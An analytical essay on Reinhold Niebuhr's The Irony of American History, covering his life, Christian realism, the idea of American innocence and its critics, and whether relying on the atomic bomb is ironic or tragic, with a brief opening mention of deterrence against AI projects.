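# Reinhold Niebuhr on American innocence and nuclear deterrence, and what his reading suggests about AI deterrence

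## Who was Niebuhr, and what had happened to American security by 1952?

Reinhold Niebuhr (1892–1971) was an American Protestant theologian and political writer who taught at Union Theological Seminary in New York from 1928 to 1960. In *The Irony of American History* (1952), he argued that the United States, which had long believed itself innocent of the old world's sins, now depended for its safety on the threat of atomic destruction. He wrote the book early in the Cold War, just after the country had lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb and gone to war in Korea. Some strategists now propose to stop any one state from dominating artificial intelligence by threatening to sabotage its projects, and Niebuhr's account of what it means for a nation to depend on a threat for its safety is relevant to that proposal too.

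### From Detroit to the State Department

Niebuhr was the son of a German immigrant pastor and became a pastor himself. In 1915, after seminary and Yale, he took over a Detroit congregation of 66 people, which had grown to nearly 700 by the time he left in 1928. He began as a preacher of the Social Gospel, a Protestant movement that applied the church's teaching to factory conditions, child labor and race relations. Most of its members were pacifists.

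Christopher Chivvis (2021), in *The Humility of Restraint*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, describes how Niebuhr gradually lost that creed through what he saw in Detroit and Europe. In Detroit, Henry Ford advertised a wage of five dollars a day, but Niebuhr noticed that Ford paid it only when the plant was open, and the plant sometimes shut for months. He reckoned that the new Model A of 1927 had cost Ford's workers fifty million dollars in lost wages. In 1923 he visited the Ruhr, which French troops had occupied to make Germany pay its war reparations, and heard stories of deportations and sexual violence from people whose language he spoke. For some years the visit strengthened his pacifism. Eventually, Chivvis argues, such experiences turned him against Woodrow Wilson's hope of a world order resting on law and goodwill. By 1932, when he published *Moral Man and Immoral Society*, Niebuhr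 had stopped believing that piety or education could bring justice without some use of force. He had also joined the Socialist Party and lost an election on its ticket.

The Second World War made Niebuhr a public figure. He founded the magazine *Christianity and Crisis* in 1941 and supported the war against Hitler. In a 1942 article, he told Christians to be "in the battle and above it". He meant that they should fight for a just cause while admitting its imperfections. Scott Erwin's Oxford thesis, *The Theological Vision of Reinhold Niebuhr's The Irony of American History*, treats that phrase as the key to everything Niebuhr wrote in these years.

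Niebuhr moved in more political circles after the war. In 1947 he helped found Americans for Democratic Action with the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr., Eleanor Roosevelt and other liberals who opposed communism abroad and wanted progressive policies at home. In June 1949 he spent three days at the State Department discussing European integration, at the invitation of George Kennan, the diplomat behind the policy of containing the Soviet Union. Erwin concedes that nobody knows what Niebuhr advised there or whether it changed anything, so his influence on Cold War liberals is much easier to document than any influence on policy.

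### Christian realism

Niebuhr brought to these circles an outlook known as Christian realism. It holds that self-interest corrupts all human action, especially the action of groups, so justice needs power as well as goodwill. This outlook is rooted in the doctrine of original sin, which Niebuhr puts plainly at the start of chapter 2 of *Irony*. He calls it an "obvious fact" that people rate themselves more highly, and look after their own interests more anxiously, than any objective view of their importance would warrant. That claim doesn't require a historical Adam, and Niebuhr read the biblical stories as symbols.

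His longer theological works explain where the bias comes from. In Erwin's summary, human beings are finite creatures who can nevertheless step back from their surroundings and look for a meaning beyond them. They find this combination hard to bear and try to escape it by putting themselves at the center of things. On this account, the sin is refusing to accept finitude, not finitude itself.

As Chivvis sets out, *Moral Man and Immoral Society* gives several reasons why groups behave worse than individuals. The sympathy that moves people to sacrifice something for a relative or a neighbor is weaker between societies. A person may give up his own advantage, but a statesman has no authority to give up the advantages of his fellow citizens, and an elected one has even less room to do so than an autocrat. Nations also lack the capacity for self-criticism that moral action requires. A state holds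 competing interests at home in check by concentrating the means of coercion, but this concentration frightens neighboring countries, and their fear makes them want more power too. Niebuhr had seen this in France, which bullied Germany after 1918 because it was afraid of it, and he concluded that there is no sharp line between defense and aggression.

The philosopher John Dewey, Niebuhr's great opponent on the left, blamed the trouble on a shortage of scientific reasoning about society, which he thought education could supply. Niebuhr replied that the people doing the reasoning have interests too. He still had some hope. Workers had won better wages by organizing against their employers, and he expected nations to restrain one another similarly, by opposing power with power. He called himself a "tamed cynic" and was wary of unrestrained cynicism.

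Friends and critics have both reasonably asked whether Niebuhr's political analysis needs his theology. Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist scholar of international politics, said that he reached much the same political conclusions without it. The theologian Stanley Hauerwas, in a passage that Erwin cites, argued that if anyone can confirm original sin by looking around, it is hard to see what Niebuhr's specifically Christian claims add. This is more of a convenience than a defect for studying his views on the bomb, because readers can test his account of how nations judge themselves against how nations behave.

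### From monopoly to massive retaliation

The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs in August 1945, and for four years no other country had such a weapon. The Soviet Union ended the monopoly on 29 August 1949, when it tested its first atomic bomb at a remote site in Kazakhstan (EBSCO, *Atomic Explosion in the USSR*). Washington learned of the test from abnormal radioactivity in the air over the northern Pacific. William Burr of the National Security Archive recounts that the director of central intelligence gave President Harry Truman a report of the radioactivity on 9 September, and that the test had come one to four years sooner than American analysts expected. Truman sounded calmer in his announcement of 23 September, saying that other nations were bound to develop the weapon eventually and that his government had always taken the probability into account (Truman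 Library, 1949).

The United States next considered building a thermonuclear, or hydrogen, bomb. An atomic bomb draws its energy from splitting heavy atoms, while a hydrogen bomb uses such an explosion to fuse light ones and can be hundreds of times more powerful. Kennan opposed building it, but an unsigned editorial that Erwin attributes to Niebuhr supported it. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), issued on 31 January, Truman said he had directed the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the "superbomb", until the world had a satisfactory plan for international control.

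Kennan's influence faded after this defeat, and his successor as head of policy planning, Paul Nitze, led the review of national strategy that produced NSC-68. According to Erwin, containment had relied heavily on economic aid and diplomacy, but now military strength came first. In the words of NSC-68, the country needed the military power "to deter, if possible, Soviet expansion and to defeat, if necessary," Soviet aggression. Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a response that would make it not worth doing. A country has to fight to defeat an attack, but it can deter one without fighting if it convinces the other side beforehand that its losses would be too great.

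In June 1950 communist North Korea invaded the South with Soviet support. American forces intervened to restore the old border at the 38th parallel, but General Douglas MacArthur led them far beyond it, and China entered the war against them. By 1951 the fighting had stalled.

Erwin considers "Streaks of Dawn in the Night", published on 12 December 1949, Niebuhr's most hopeful article of the Cold War. In it Niebuhr wrote that the chances of avoiding conflict were brighter than they had been for a long time. Truman had announced the Soviet bomb eleven weeks earlier, so the end of the American nuclear monopoly does not seem by itself to have alarmed Niebuhr very much. He grew gloomy at the time of Nitze's review and the Korean War, when he began to fear that war with the Soviet Union was inevitable and that national pride was pulling his country deeper into Asia.

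After the book appeared, the United States exploded "Mike", the first hydrogen device, at Eniwetok in the Pacific on 1 November 1952, according to *This Day In History*. *God Blinked but Herman Didn't* (2010), a chapter in a history of American foreign-policy thought, records that both powers had hydrogen weapons by the end of 1953. Long-range missiles followed within a few years. In January 1954 John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, declared that the United States would rely mainly on its capacity to retaliate at once, by means and at places of its own choosing. The press called this "massive retaliation".

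The bomb Niebuhr wrote about in *Irony* was the atomic bomb. Nobody had yet tested a thermonuclear device, and bombers would have had to carry the weapons to their targets. Neither side could yet count on destroying the other within minutes, so arguments that depend on that ability belong to a later period.

### The book and its first readers

*Irony* grew out of two sets of lectures. Niebuhr says in the preface that he gave the first at Westminster College in Fulton, Missouri, in May 1949 and the second at Northwestern University in January 1951, and that they make up chapters 2 to 7. At Fulton he talked mostly about the United States, in the gymnasium where Winston Churchill had talked about the Soviet threat in his "Iron Curtain" address three years before. The week Niebuhr spoke there, news came of the end of the Soviet blockade of Berlin. The Soviet test, the hydrogen bomb decision and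 the Chinese entry into Korea all fell between the two sets of lectures, which helps to explain why a book that began as a reflection on national character deals so much with danger.

Niebuhr adopted irony as the book's framework late in the writing. He had meant to call the book *This Nation Under God*, and according to Erwin, he told Schlesinger of the new title and framework only in November 1951, about two months before publication. He then went back through the largely finished manuscript and added a preface to define his terms. His fullest explanations of irony are therefore at the beginning and end of the book, in the preface, chapter 1 and chapter 8.

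Niebuhr had sent the manuscript to Schlesinger for correction. The preface thanks Schlesinger for "important amendments", but Erwin concludes from their letters that Niebuhr took very few of his suggestions. Schlesinger had suggested, for example, that the gap between America's professed belief in equality and its treatment of Black people was an irony that deserved comment, but Niebuhr left it out. James K. A. Smith points out the same omission in *Reading The Irony of American History 70 years later* (2022), since Niebuhr could write of the justice "we" had established while segregation was still the law in much of the country.

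Niebuhr had a stroke in February 1952 and was still recovering when the reviews came out, many of them warm. Time called the book "thoughtful and hardheaded" and summarized it fairly and at length. The critic Northrop Frye said in a Canadian radio talk from about 1952, reprinted in McMaster University's *Reinhold Niebuhr*, that Americans had expected to live outside the world and now found themselves practically holding it up, like Atlas. Frye had been harder on Niebuhr's previous book, in which everyone seemed to him to be out of step "but our Reinhold". The historian C. Vann Woodward borrowed the new book's idea of irony for an address called "The Irony of Southern History".

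Smith remembers "widespread acclaim", but Erwin, who went through the reviews, calls them mixed. The difference lies in how reviewers treated the religion. Most admired Niebuhr's ironic view of history and ignored or dismissed the faith behind it. The philosopher Morton White, a follower of Dewey, saw that Niebuhr meant the two to go together and rejected both. He did not think that noticing history's ironic failures committed anyone to a doctrine of sin, and he thought people would do better to rely on reason and trial and error.

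Niebuhr had partly conceded the point in chapter 8. He wrote that some ironies in recent American history were obvious to any observer who was critical of the country without being hostile to it, and that only a consistent reading of history as ironic depended on faith. A secular reader can therefore ask, case by case, whether the word "ironic" fits.

### Pathos, tragedy and irony

Niebuhr uses "irony" in a narrower sense than ordinary speech does, and in the preface he defines it by contrast with pathos and tragedy. Pathos is suffering that calls for pity and for which the sufferer is not responsible, such as that of people in a camp for displaced persons, an example from chapter 8. Tragedy is a conscious choice of evil for the sake of a good, as when Creon, in the Greek play, upholds the claims of the state at the expense of Antigone's duty to her family. Irony is an incongruity that looks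 accidental but comes from an unconscious defect in the actor's own virtue, strength or wisdom. For example, a wise man's ignorance is ironic only if he is ignorant because he is so sure of his wisdom.

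## What did Niebuhr mean by calling America an innocent nation?

Chapter 2 of *Irony*, "The Innocent Nation in an Innocent World", applies this idea to a whole country. Niebuhr used "innocence" to mean a nation's belief that it is free of the self-interest and guilt that mark other powers. People can hold the belief sincerely, and parts of it may be true. It leads to irony because a nation so sure of its virtue stops examining how its power serves its interests. Niebuhr thought only the Soviet communists made greater claims to innocence than Americans did. He spends much of the chapter asking where Americans got the belief and how it survived their rise to world power.

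### Puritans and Jeffersonians

Niebuhr traces the idea of American innocence to two traditions that disagreed about human nature. The Puritans of New England were Calvinists and thought it deeply corrupt. Thomas Jefferson and his circle in Virginia took their ideas from the Enlightenment and blamed human vices on tyranny and overcrowding. Yet both groups concluded that God had set America apart to make a new beginning for mankind.

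The Puritans started with the church. Niebuhr quotes Edward Johnson, a chronicler of early New England, who believed that Christ had shown his authority over the churches there more fully than ever before. Johnson also expected "new churches and a new commonwealth together", so he was already making claims for the society as well as its religion. In 1783 Ezra Stiles, the president of Yale, preached in Hartford at the annual election of Connecticut's governor and legislature. Earlier preachers had spoken of a covenant between God and New England, but Stiles extended it to all citizens of the United States, whatever their denomination, and called the nation "God's American Israel".

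Chapter 3 explains how people who believed in original sin came to think so well of themselves. The first settlers expected hardship. In 1663 the minister John Higginson reminded the Massachusetts legislature that most settlers had not come for wealth and had no good reason to expect any, and he thanked God for the comfort they now enjoyed. Niebuhr admires that gratitude. But the Puritans also believed in special providence, the doctrine that God sends favors and misfortunes in response to particular conduct, so the poet Michael Wigglesworth blamed the drought of 1662 on New England's pride. In such a rich country favors were much more common than droughts, and by the same reasoning each favor was evidence that the colonists had earned it. First Things' *American Ironies*, which questions other parts of the book, credits Niebuhr with a great deal of insight on this point.

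The Jeffersonians reached the same view because they believed Americans had broken with tyranny and had so much land that they need never develop the vices of crowded Europe. Jefferson wrote that if all the sovereigns of Europe set out to free their subjects' minds, a thousand years would not bring those subjects to the point where ordinary Americans were starting. He thought European governments had divided their nations into wolves and sheep. Niebuhr finds this understandable as a judgment on decaying feudal societies but unfair to Britain, where the settlement of 1689 already contained the seeds of democracy. In chapter 4 he adds that Britain and the smaller monarchies of northern and western Europe became democracies at least as good as the American one.

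Niebuhr thinks the Jeffersonians also misunderstood desire. Like Tom Paine, they assumed that people want to follow their trade and enjoy its fruits in peace, so that enough land would leave them little to fight about. Niebuhr answers that desires grow with the means of satisfying them, and that people compete for power and standing however much they own. Jefferson trusted American virtue only while the country remained agricultural, because he thought that people who depended on others for their living became servile. According to Niebuhr, the results of industrialization were less terrible than Jefferson had feared, largely because workers organized to match the power of their employers, a kind of collective action that Jefferson had considered incompatible with justice.

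Niebuhr cites Alexis de Tocqueville, a Frenchman who traveled through the United States in the 1830s, to show that the belief outlived the founders. When Tocqueville praised American freedom, his hosts replied that few nations were worthy of it. When he praised the country's morals, they said that a visitor from corrupt nations must be astonished. Tocqueville called this a "troublesome and garrulous patriotism". Niebuhr grants that every nation has its own form of spiritual pride, and a note to chapter 4 mentions British, German, Italian and Russian examples. The American form was the belief that the nation had left the vices of Europe behind.

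This evidence consists of sermons, letters, verse and a traveler's anecdotes, and Niebuhr chose passages that agree with one another. They show that prominent Americans talked this way over two centuries, but much less about how many people believed it or how far it affected what governments did. Niebuhr admits in the preface that he has no expert knowledge of American history and apologizes for his errors.

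### From weakness to world power

Niebuhr says that for about a century the United States had too little power abroad to be guilty of misusing it. As the economy grew, the country tried to stay innocent by refusing the responsibilities that came with its strength. Woodrow Wilson at first called the war of 1914 a matter of trade rivalries that need not concern Americans, but he later led them into it to make the world "safe for democracy". Niebuhr thinks that national interest drew the country in and that Americans hardly dared to admit this to themselves, but he does not dismiss the slogan as insincere. He argues that every nation refuses to fight unless its interests are in danger, and then can keep fighting only by proving that much more than its interests is at stake.

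After that war the self-described realists wanted to withdraw because they thought the country had done more for the world than prudence allowed. They gave isolationism most of its strength, under the slogan "America First". Pacifists and other idealists joined them, hoping that neutrality would keep the nation free of guilt. Niebuhr credits the idealists with dimly sensing that nobody can wield power without guilt, but he thinks they overlooked the guilt of a strong country that stands aside. He says we can deny our responsibilities to other people in two ways, by dominating them or by withdrawing from them. Geography and national myth made withdrawal more tempting to Americans. The Second World War then left them with more power than any other nation and a new determination to use it. By 1952, using it responsibly included keeping atomic weapons ready.

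*American Ironies* objects to the general principle here, that power always involves guilt because no use of it is free of self-interest. First Things asks in reply whether a gift can ever be given. The objection has some force, because if every use of power involves guilt, that guilt tells us little about any particular country. But Niebuhr's account of innocence can rest on the more modest claim that American interests shaped American policy more often than Americans noticed, which historians can check case by case.

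He says they failed to notice because their power was mostly economic, and economic power is "covert". In chapter 1 he contrasts the medieval knight, whose horse everyone could recognize as a symbol of military power, with a modern commercial community, whose power lies in stocks and bonds in a bank vault. A country that puts a garrison in its neighbor's capital knows it is ruling someone. But if its companies only buy the neighbor's crops and lend it money, it can regard the relationship as trade, even when the neighbor has no other buyer or lender.

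Commercial societies also had a theory that made such power harder to see. Their economists taught that a free exchange benefits both sides and that competition keeps self-interest within bounds. On this view, government power was the one to worry about. In chapter 5, Niebuhr accepts that there is a good deal of truth in the economics but says that it ignores how unequal the parties to a bargain may be. He adds that Jefferson's followers had wanted weak government because they feared it would serve the rich, and that wealthy Americans later adopted the same maxim to protect themselves from a government that was trying to serve everyone else.

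Niebuhr saw two effects of this innocence on foreign policy. Americans were hurt when Asians who had received their aid called them imperialists. Americans also tended to go straight from offering money to threatening force, because they had little experience of the mixture of loyalties, fears and resentments that motivates other nations. He thought the business community was especially prone to this, since people who had never recognized the power they used every day were likely to become cynical when they finally saw power used openly.

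The argument is plausible, but Niebuhr hardly documents it. In chapter 6 he writes that American economic power "produced a great deal of covert imperialism", but he does not name a company, a loan or a country.

In chapter 2, Niebuhr writes that the country's early expansion across the continent, which took in Florida, Texas, California and Oregon regardless of other governments' claims, "was not innocent" and expressed a new community's will to power. Land-hungry settlers provided most of the force, and the government and army played only a secondary role, which made it easier for Americans to overlook that they were building an empire. In chapter 4, he quotes a congressman who argued during the Oregon debate that a home for the world's oppressed would need more territory.

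This passage fits poorly with another in the same paragraph, where Niebuhr says that for a century Americans lived in "the reality of innocency" in their foreign relations. He may have meant only that they stayed out of European rivalries. But Spain had held Florida, and Mexico had held Texas and California, so taking them was foreign policy too. If there was a period of real innocence, it seems to have been very short.

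### Innocent "by definition"

Niebuhr compares this with the Soviet Union, which claimed innocence as part of its official doctrine. Communists taught that private property had corrupted mankind and that abolishing it would restore an original harmony. In their view, industrial workers owned nothing and so had no selfish interests to defend, which meant that a state ruled in their name could not exploit anyone. Nikolai Bukharin, a leading Bolshevik theorist, told the American editor Hamilton Fish Armstrong that rivalry between communist states was impossible "by definition". On this theory, wars came from capitalists competing for raw materials and markets, which communist countries would not do.

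Once someone accepts the definition, no evidence about Soviet conduct can count against the conclusion. The Soviet leaders had enormous power over other people because they controlled both the government and the economy. But they did not own the factories, and the doctrine recognized no other source of selfish interest, so believers had no grounds to suspect them. For the same reason, believers did not see Russia's domination of its smaller communist neighbors. Niebuhr thought the Soviet rulers might still believe all this themselves.

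Niebuhr finds milder forms of the same thinking in the United States. Americans saw Europe as the source of corruption, much as communists saw property, and both expected conflict to fade once there was enough for everyone. Americans found it almost as hard as communists did to imagine an honest critic, because they supposed that "only malice could prompt criticism of any of our actions". Niebuhr even uses Bukharin's phrase against his own side, remarking that Americans thought their nation was "by definition" non-imperialistic.

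Niebuhr calls the American version milder because Americans did not hold it consistently and never gave anyone enough power to act on it without restraint. He credits these limits on power partly to Calvinism. John Cotton, a Puritan minister, had warned people to give no man more power than they were content for him to use, "for use it they will". Niebuhr also quotes James Bryce, a British observer, who described the Constitution as the work of men who believed in original sin. Niebuhr considers American practice wiser than American theory. Business leaders, for example, praised unrestricted liberty but signed five-year contracts with labor unions. And because the country had kept its political freedom, anyone could challenge its pretensions in public.

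This is a good argument about domestic politics but much weaker for foreign policy. Elections, courts and unions restrain the powerful on behalf of people who can use them, and foreigners mostly cannot. Niebuhr comes close to conceding this in chapter 7, where he says democracies cannot distribute power between nations as they do at home. He hopes instead that allies and the United Nations will criticize American policy and that Americans will be humble enough to listen, but a nation that believes its critics must be malicious will find it hard to listen.

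### Slavery, Native Americans and empire

Many people inside the country could not use its safeguards either, and this is the strongest case Niebuhr's critics have. Smith objects to Niebuhr's claim in chapter 2 that American pretensions of innocence "fortunately" have not resulted in the same evils as Soviet ones. Smith argues that only someone who ignored slavery and the "genocidal dispossession of indigenous peoples" could find that plausible. He also objects to Niebuhr's praise in chapter 5 for America's success in "insuring domestic tranquillity". Three years after the book came out, white men in Mississippi lynched Emmett Till, a 14-year-old Black boy, and Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat on a bus in Alabama.

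Niebuhr says outright that American expansion was not innocent. In chapter 3 he lists the conquest of the continent among the lucky circumstances that made Americans prosperous, though they credited their prosperity to their virtue. In chapter 6 he says that the arrogance of imperial power reinforced racial prejudice. But he never names the Native peoples the settlers displaced, and the land he describes in chapter 2 seems to contain only rival sovereignties.

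Niebuhr discusses slavery in chapter 8 through Abraham Lincoln, whom he admires for condemning it without claiming that God was simply on his side. There he calls communist tyranny "certainly as wrong as the slavery which Lincoln opposed". If the two are equally wrong, the United States had produced an evil on the Soviet scale at least once, and Niebuhr should have qualified the comparison in chapter 2. He might have replied that slavery came from greed and had little to do with the belief in national innocence.

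The Hartford sermon makes that reply difficult. In the part reprinted as *A new enlargement of Japheth*, Stiles (1783) argued that settlers of European descent were fulfilling a biblical prophecy about the sons of Noah. He said that fewer than 50,000 Native people remained east of the Mississippi, that Protestant settlers had generally bought their land and paid ten times its value, and that the Indians were probably descended from the Canaanites whom Joshua had driven out. He called slavery "unrighteous", but he believed that Indians and Africans in America were rapidly decreasing and might "gradually vanish", and he expected God's providence to end slavery in this way. His faith in the nation's calling let him see the disappearance of two peoples as part of a good plan. This is a strong example of innocence doing harm, but Niebuhr took only the title and the phrase "God's American Israel"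 from the sermon.

Niebuhr's account also has a gap on overseas empire. In chapter 6 he writes that Americans "did not seek to govern other peoples politically", but the United States had ruled the Philippines from 1899 until 1946, apart from the Japanese occupation. In chapter 4 he quotes Senator Albert Beveridge, who argued in the Senate for keeping the Philippines and said that God had prepared Americans to "administer government among savage and senile peoples". Niebuhr treats such talk as an exception to a dream that was usually about setting an example.

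In *American Innocence*, his side of an exchange with the historian Andrew Bacevich, the theologian James Fredericks (2014) fills some of these gaps, though he doesn't criticize Niebuhr for them. He argues that Americans' firm belief in their pure motives and divine mission led to genocide against indigenous peoples and the colonization of Hawaii and the Philippines, which he considers ironic in Niebuhr's sense. He says Jefferson was a hypocrite for declaring all men equal while living off slave labor, and finds the irony instead in Jefferson's dream of a nation of independent farmers, which became a nation of factories. The same distinction between hypocrisy and irony should apply to expansion. A settler who sincerely thought he was bringing civilization may be an ironic figure, but one who knew he was taking another people's land and wanted it anyway was simply doing wrong.

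Smith does not want readers to give up the book. He suggests that its blind spots illustrate its thesis, because Niebuhr was so alert to self-deception and still missed so much. This generous reading doesn't quite fit Niebuhr's definition, which requires the failing to be unconscious. Niebuhr knew about racial injustice. Schlesinger had told him before publication that the treatment of Black Americans deserved comment, and Fredericks recalls that Niebuhr had taken courageous public stands against the Ku Klux Klan as a young pastor. He left the subject out, perhaps because he was writing about communism and foreign policy.

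C. Vann Woodward's essay *Myths of Innocence and Guilt*, written a generation later, helps explain how a country can know of such wrongs and still feel innocent. Nineteenth-century Americans often attacked slavery and the mistreatment of Indians, he writes, but they blamed slaveholders for the first and frontiersmen for the second. This let them see the nation as a whole as innocent and look forward to being rid of the culprits. Woodward was equally critical of the later fashion for treating American history as one long crime. Americans who had once thought their country uniquely good now thought it uniquely guilty, and they still looked to themselves for the cause of whatever went wrong elsewhere.

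## Why is relying on the bomb ironic, if threatening annihilation is tragic?

Niebuhr thought the atomic bomb had made the American belief in innocence absurd. In chapter 2 of *Irony* he says that the "innocent" nation reached the "ironic climax of its history" when it became the custodian of the ultimate weapon. Yet in the preface he gives having to threaten atomic destruction to keep the peace as an example of tragedy. This is puzzling because he defines a tragic choice as conscious and an ironic failing as unconscious.

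Niebuhr did not change his mind between the preface and the chapter. He describes the bomb as a tragic dilemma in chapters 1 and 8, and in chapter 2 he writes "tragic dilemma" only two paragraphs after "ironic climax". Hasty revision may explain some of this, since he settled on irony late and may have attached the word to a lecture passage he first thought of as tragic. Erwin reports that no transcript of the Fulton lectures seems to exist, so this guess is hard to check. But Niebuhr's ironic reading of the bomb is older than the book's title. Erwin shows that he had already connected irony with atomic weapons in *Faith and History* (1949), where he observed that the tools which had protected people from nature now put them in greater danger from one another.

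### One threat, two descriptions

Both words can apply if they describe different things. The decision to threaten annihilation is tragic because American leaders made it knowingly, to prevent a war and protect their allies. The irony is the contrast between that decision and what Americans believed about themselves.

Classics of Strategy's *Reinhold Niebuhr, The Irony of American History (1952)*, a long commentary on the book, makes nearly the same distinction. It treats the atomic threat as purely tragic and finds the irony in American innocence, which goes back to the first settlers. It also treats the bomb as a surface-level issue of the 1950s compared with those older ironies. This understates the bomb's importance in chapter 2, where Niebuhr presents it as the culmination of the whole history of American innocence.

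President Truman's attitude to the bombing of Japan illustrates the difference between tragedy and irony, although it concerns the bomb's use rather than the threat of it. According to *‘Serenity’ in an Uncertain Age*, an article on Niebuhr that draws on the historian Gar Alperovitz, Truman privately expressed ambivalence and even horror at the human cost. In public he defended the decision by pointing to Japan's refusal to surrender and the 100,000 Allied casualties expected in an invasion. A leader who orders something that horrifies him because he thinks the alternative is worse is close to Niebuhr's idea of a tragic figure. Citizens who hear only the public defense can keep believing their country is innocent.

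Niebuhr says in chapter 1 that the ironic elements in recent history matter more than the tragic ones. His reason becomes clearer in chapter 8, where he discusses the Greek myth of Prometheus, whom Zeus punished for bringing the arts of civilization to mankind. If every human achievement offends the gods in this way, knowledge inevitably leads to destruction. Niebuhr admits that atomic energy had made this view seem more plausible, but he rejects it. He thinks people have a right to master nature, so splitting the atom was not itself a sin. In his view, people become destructive when they forget the limits of their own power, wisdom and virtue.

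By Niebuhr's definition, tragedy calls for admiration as well as pity, so a nation that saw its situation as purely tragic could admire itself for bearing a hard fate. Irony is less flattering, but it leaves people something they can correct. Time made this point in its review, describing irony as "not so final as tragedy".

### The argument of chapter 2

Niebuhr does not number his steps, but the "ironic climax" passage rests on four premises:

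1. A nation in danger will not give up a weapon that might save it.
2. The freedom or survival of America's allies depends on the American threat to use the bomb.
3. If the United States used the bomb, it would incur terrible guilt.
4. Americans had thought it easy to tell justice from injustice, and had believed themselves peculiarly innocent.

The United States will keep the bomb and go on threatening to use it because it is in danger and its allies rely on it. It therefore stands ready to do something terrible, and Niebuhr calls the guilt for such an act, before it is done, "prospective guilt". Whether readiness alone can make anyone guilty is a question for moral philosophy. This argument would apply to any country with a bomb and allies to protect, and it explains only why the dilemma is tragic. The irony depends on what Americans had believed about themselves.

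Niebuhr writes that no nation in danger is "morally able" to do without weapons that might ensure its survival. This could mean either that such a nation has no right to give them up or that it lacks the strength to. The second reading better fits his next remark, that nations, unlike some individuals, cannot prefer a noble death to a "morally ambiguous survival". In chapter 7 he adds that nations can make great sacrifices for their liberty, but only with some prospect of success. A private citizen may long to keep his hands clean, yet find himself flying a bomber so that his community can survive. In chapter 3 Niebuhr says that such a man will "suffer the conscience pricks of the damned".

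If nations cannot give up such weapons, that explains why the United States kept the bomb, but it doesn't show that keeping it was right. The moral case then depends on what the United States owed its allies. A people might accept its own destruction for the sake of its conscience, but it has less right to accept the destruction of others who rely on it. Niebuhr offers little evidence that the allies did depend on the bomb, saying only that "Mr. Winston Churchill and other Europeans" had assured Americans that they did.

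Niebuhr gives better reasons for thinking that using the bomb would be terrible. Erwin reads him as saying that using it would leave the country guilty even if it saved millions of American lives. In chapter 1, Niebuhr doubts that a war fought with such weapons would leave enough, physically or socially, for either side to rebuild a civilization. He also thinks the winners would have so much unchallenged power that their rule over the world would almost certainly be unjust.

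This makes the position he had taken in the war against Hitler somewhat harder to defend. According to Stirling (2020), Niebuhr had let Americans recognize that war was tragic without disavowing its responsible use against a greater evil. That reasoning requires that victory save something worth the destruction. In chapter 2 Niebuhr treats the bomb as the old moral problem of war "raised to a final pitch", but if the winners might not have a civilization left, the problem has changed in kind as well as degree. The reasoning can still support a threat that prevents the war, but it gives much less support to carrying the threat out.

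### Did innocence produce the bomb?

In chapter 8, Niebuhr writes that a contrast is merely comic, not ironic, until "one element in the contrast is found to be the source of the other". A proud man's fall, for example, is ironic only if his pride helped cause it. By this test, America's reliance on the bomb is ironic only if the country's belief in its own innocence helped make it dependent on the weapon.

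On Niebuhr's own premises, the United States would have kept the bomb even without its illusions of innocence, because any nation in danger will keep a weapon that might save it. Britain, which had run an empire for centuries and could hardly think itself new to power, tested an atomic bomb in October 1952. The Soviet bomb does not help show whether such illusions were necessary, because Niebuhr thought the Soviet leaders had even greater illusions of innocence than the Americans.

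Niebuhr comes closer to identifying a hidden link in what he calls a "footnote" to the passage. He says that American power came from efficient industry and successful natural science, and that Americans had expected science and business to make reason triumph over power and passion. In chapter 1 he says that no country had worked harder to protect itself from the hazards of nature, and in chapter 3 he observes that the techniques that made life comfortable also made the weapons. In chapter 4 he argues that the same techniques had made the United States powerful but had also tied the world so closely together that the country had less control over its own destiny than it had when it was weak.

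Relying on the bomb fits one of the examples in Niebuhr's definition of irony, in which security turns into insecurity because people rely on it too much. Americans trusted technology to make them safe, and it put them in danger. But physicists and engineers could have built the bomb without believing that science would make mankind reasonable, so that belief better explains why Americans found the danger so bewildering than why the danger arose.

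American innocence may have helped produce the bomb indirectly, through the country's isolation between the wars. Classics of Strategy suggests that if Americans had been less attached to their innocence, they might have used their power to prevent the Second World War, during which the United States built the bomb. But this argument depends on several guesses about what would have happened otherwise, and Niebuhr does not make it himself.

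Niebuhr says in chapter 1 that the United States could act responsibly toward other nations only by "courting the prospective guilt of the atomic bomb". In chapter 8 he counts this among the country's ironic failures, because the country took on guilt through the very responsibilities that expressed its virtue. But he applies his categories more loosely than he defines them. Although virtue did lead to guilt, the leaders who accepted the responsibility knew about the bomb, so no unconscious weakness was at work, and by his own definition the word should be "tragic".

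### Two ways out that Niebuhr rejected

Innocence has a clearer effect on what a nation does once it has the bomb. Niebuhr warns at the end of chapter 2 that if Americans keep their illusions, they will either flee from responsibilities that involve "unavoidable guilt" or fall into "avoidable guilt" through too much confidence in their own virtue. He does not say outright who would make which mistake, but the warning fits two groups he has just criticized, the idealists and the realists.

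Niebuhr's labels can mislead. The realists in this passage are people who think that a good cause justifies any weapon, not followers of his own Christian realism. In an article on postwar plans, Niebuhr (1942) had used "realists" for people who doubted that the world could form a single government. In chapter 1 of *Irony*, he classes as idealists those who insist that any measure in a good cause must be virtuous. This last usage makes some sense, because people who would give up the weapon and people who declare it clean both want a clear conscience.

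Some idealists hoped to escape the dilemma through world government. Fagley's *World Government vs. World Community* (2021, a reprint of an older article) reports that church leaders had made world government one of their two long-term goals for international society, alongside a world community with common moral principles. Niebuhr agrees that the world needs political unity, but accuses the idealists of concluding that it must be possible because it is necessary.

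In chapter 7, Niebuhr argues that world government is out of reach. Communities hold together partly through kinship, geography, language and shared history, which a constitution cannot create. Even the Atlantic allies, who had a common culture and urgent common tasks, could not become one community by a single act of will. A world government would also face Soviet opposition. For generations it would lack the authority to redistribute power among nations, so the United States would remain just as dominant within it.

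These are good reasons to doubt that world government could remove the danger of the 1950s. They are weaker reasons to doubt limited agreements on weapons, since two enemies can sign a treaty without becoming a community.

Other idealists wanted the country to renounce atomic weapons. Niebuhr dismisses this in one sentence as "the old pacifist escape from the dilemma of war itself". That is too quick, because a government could give up atomic bombs and still defend itself with tanks and aircraft. He gives a better answer in chapter 8, that the alternatives to the dilemma would sacrifice the security of civilization. But that answer again depends on whether the allies needed the bomb, and he had largely taken Churchill's word that they did.

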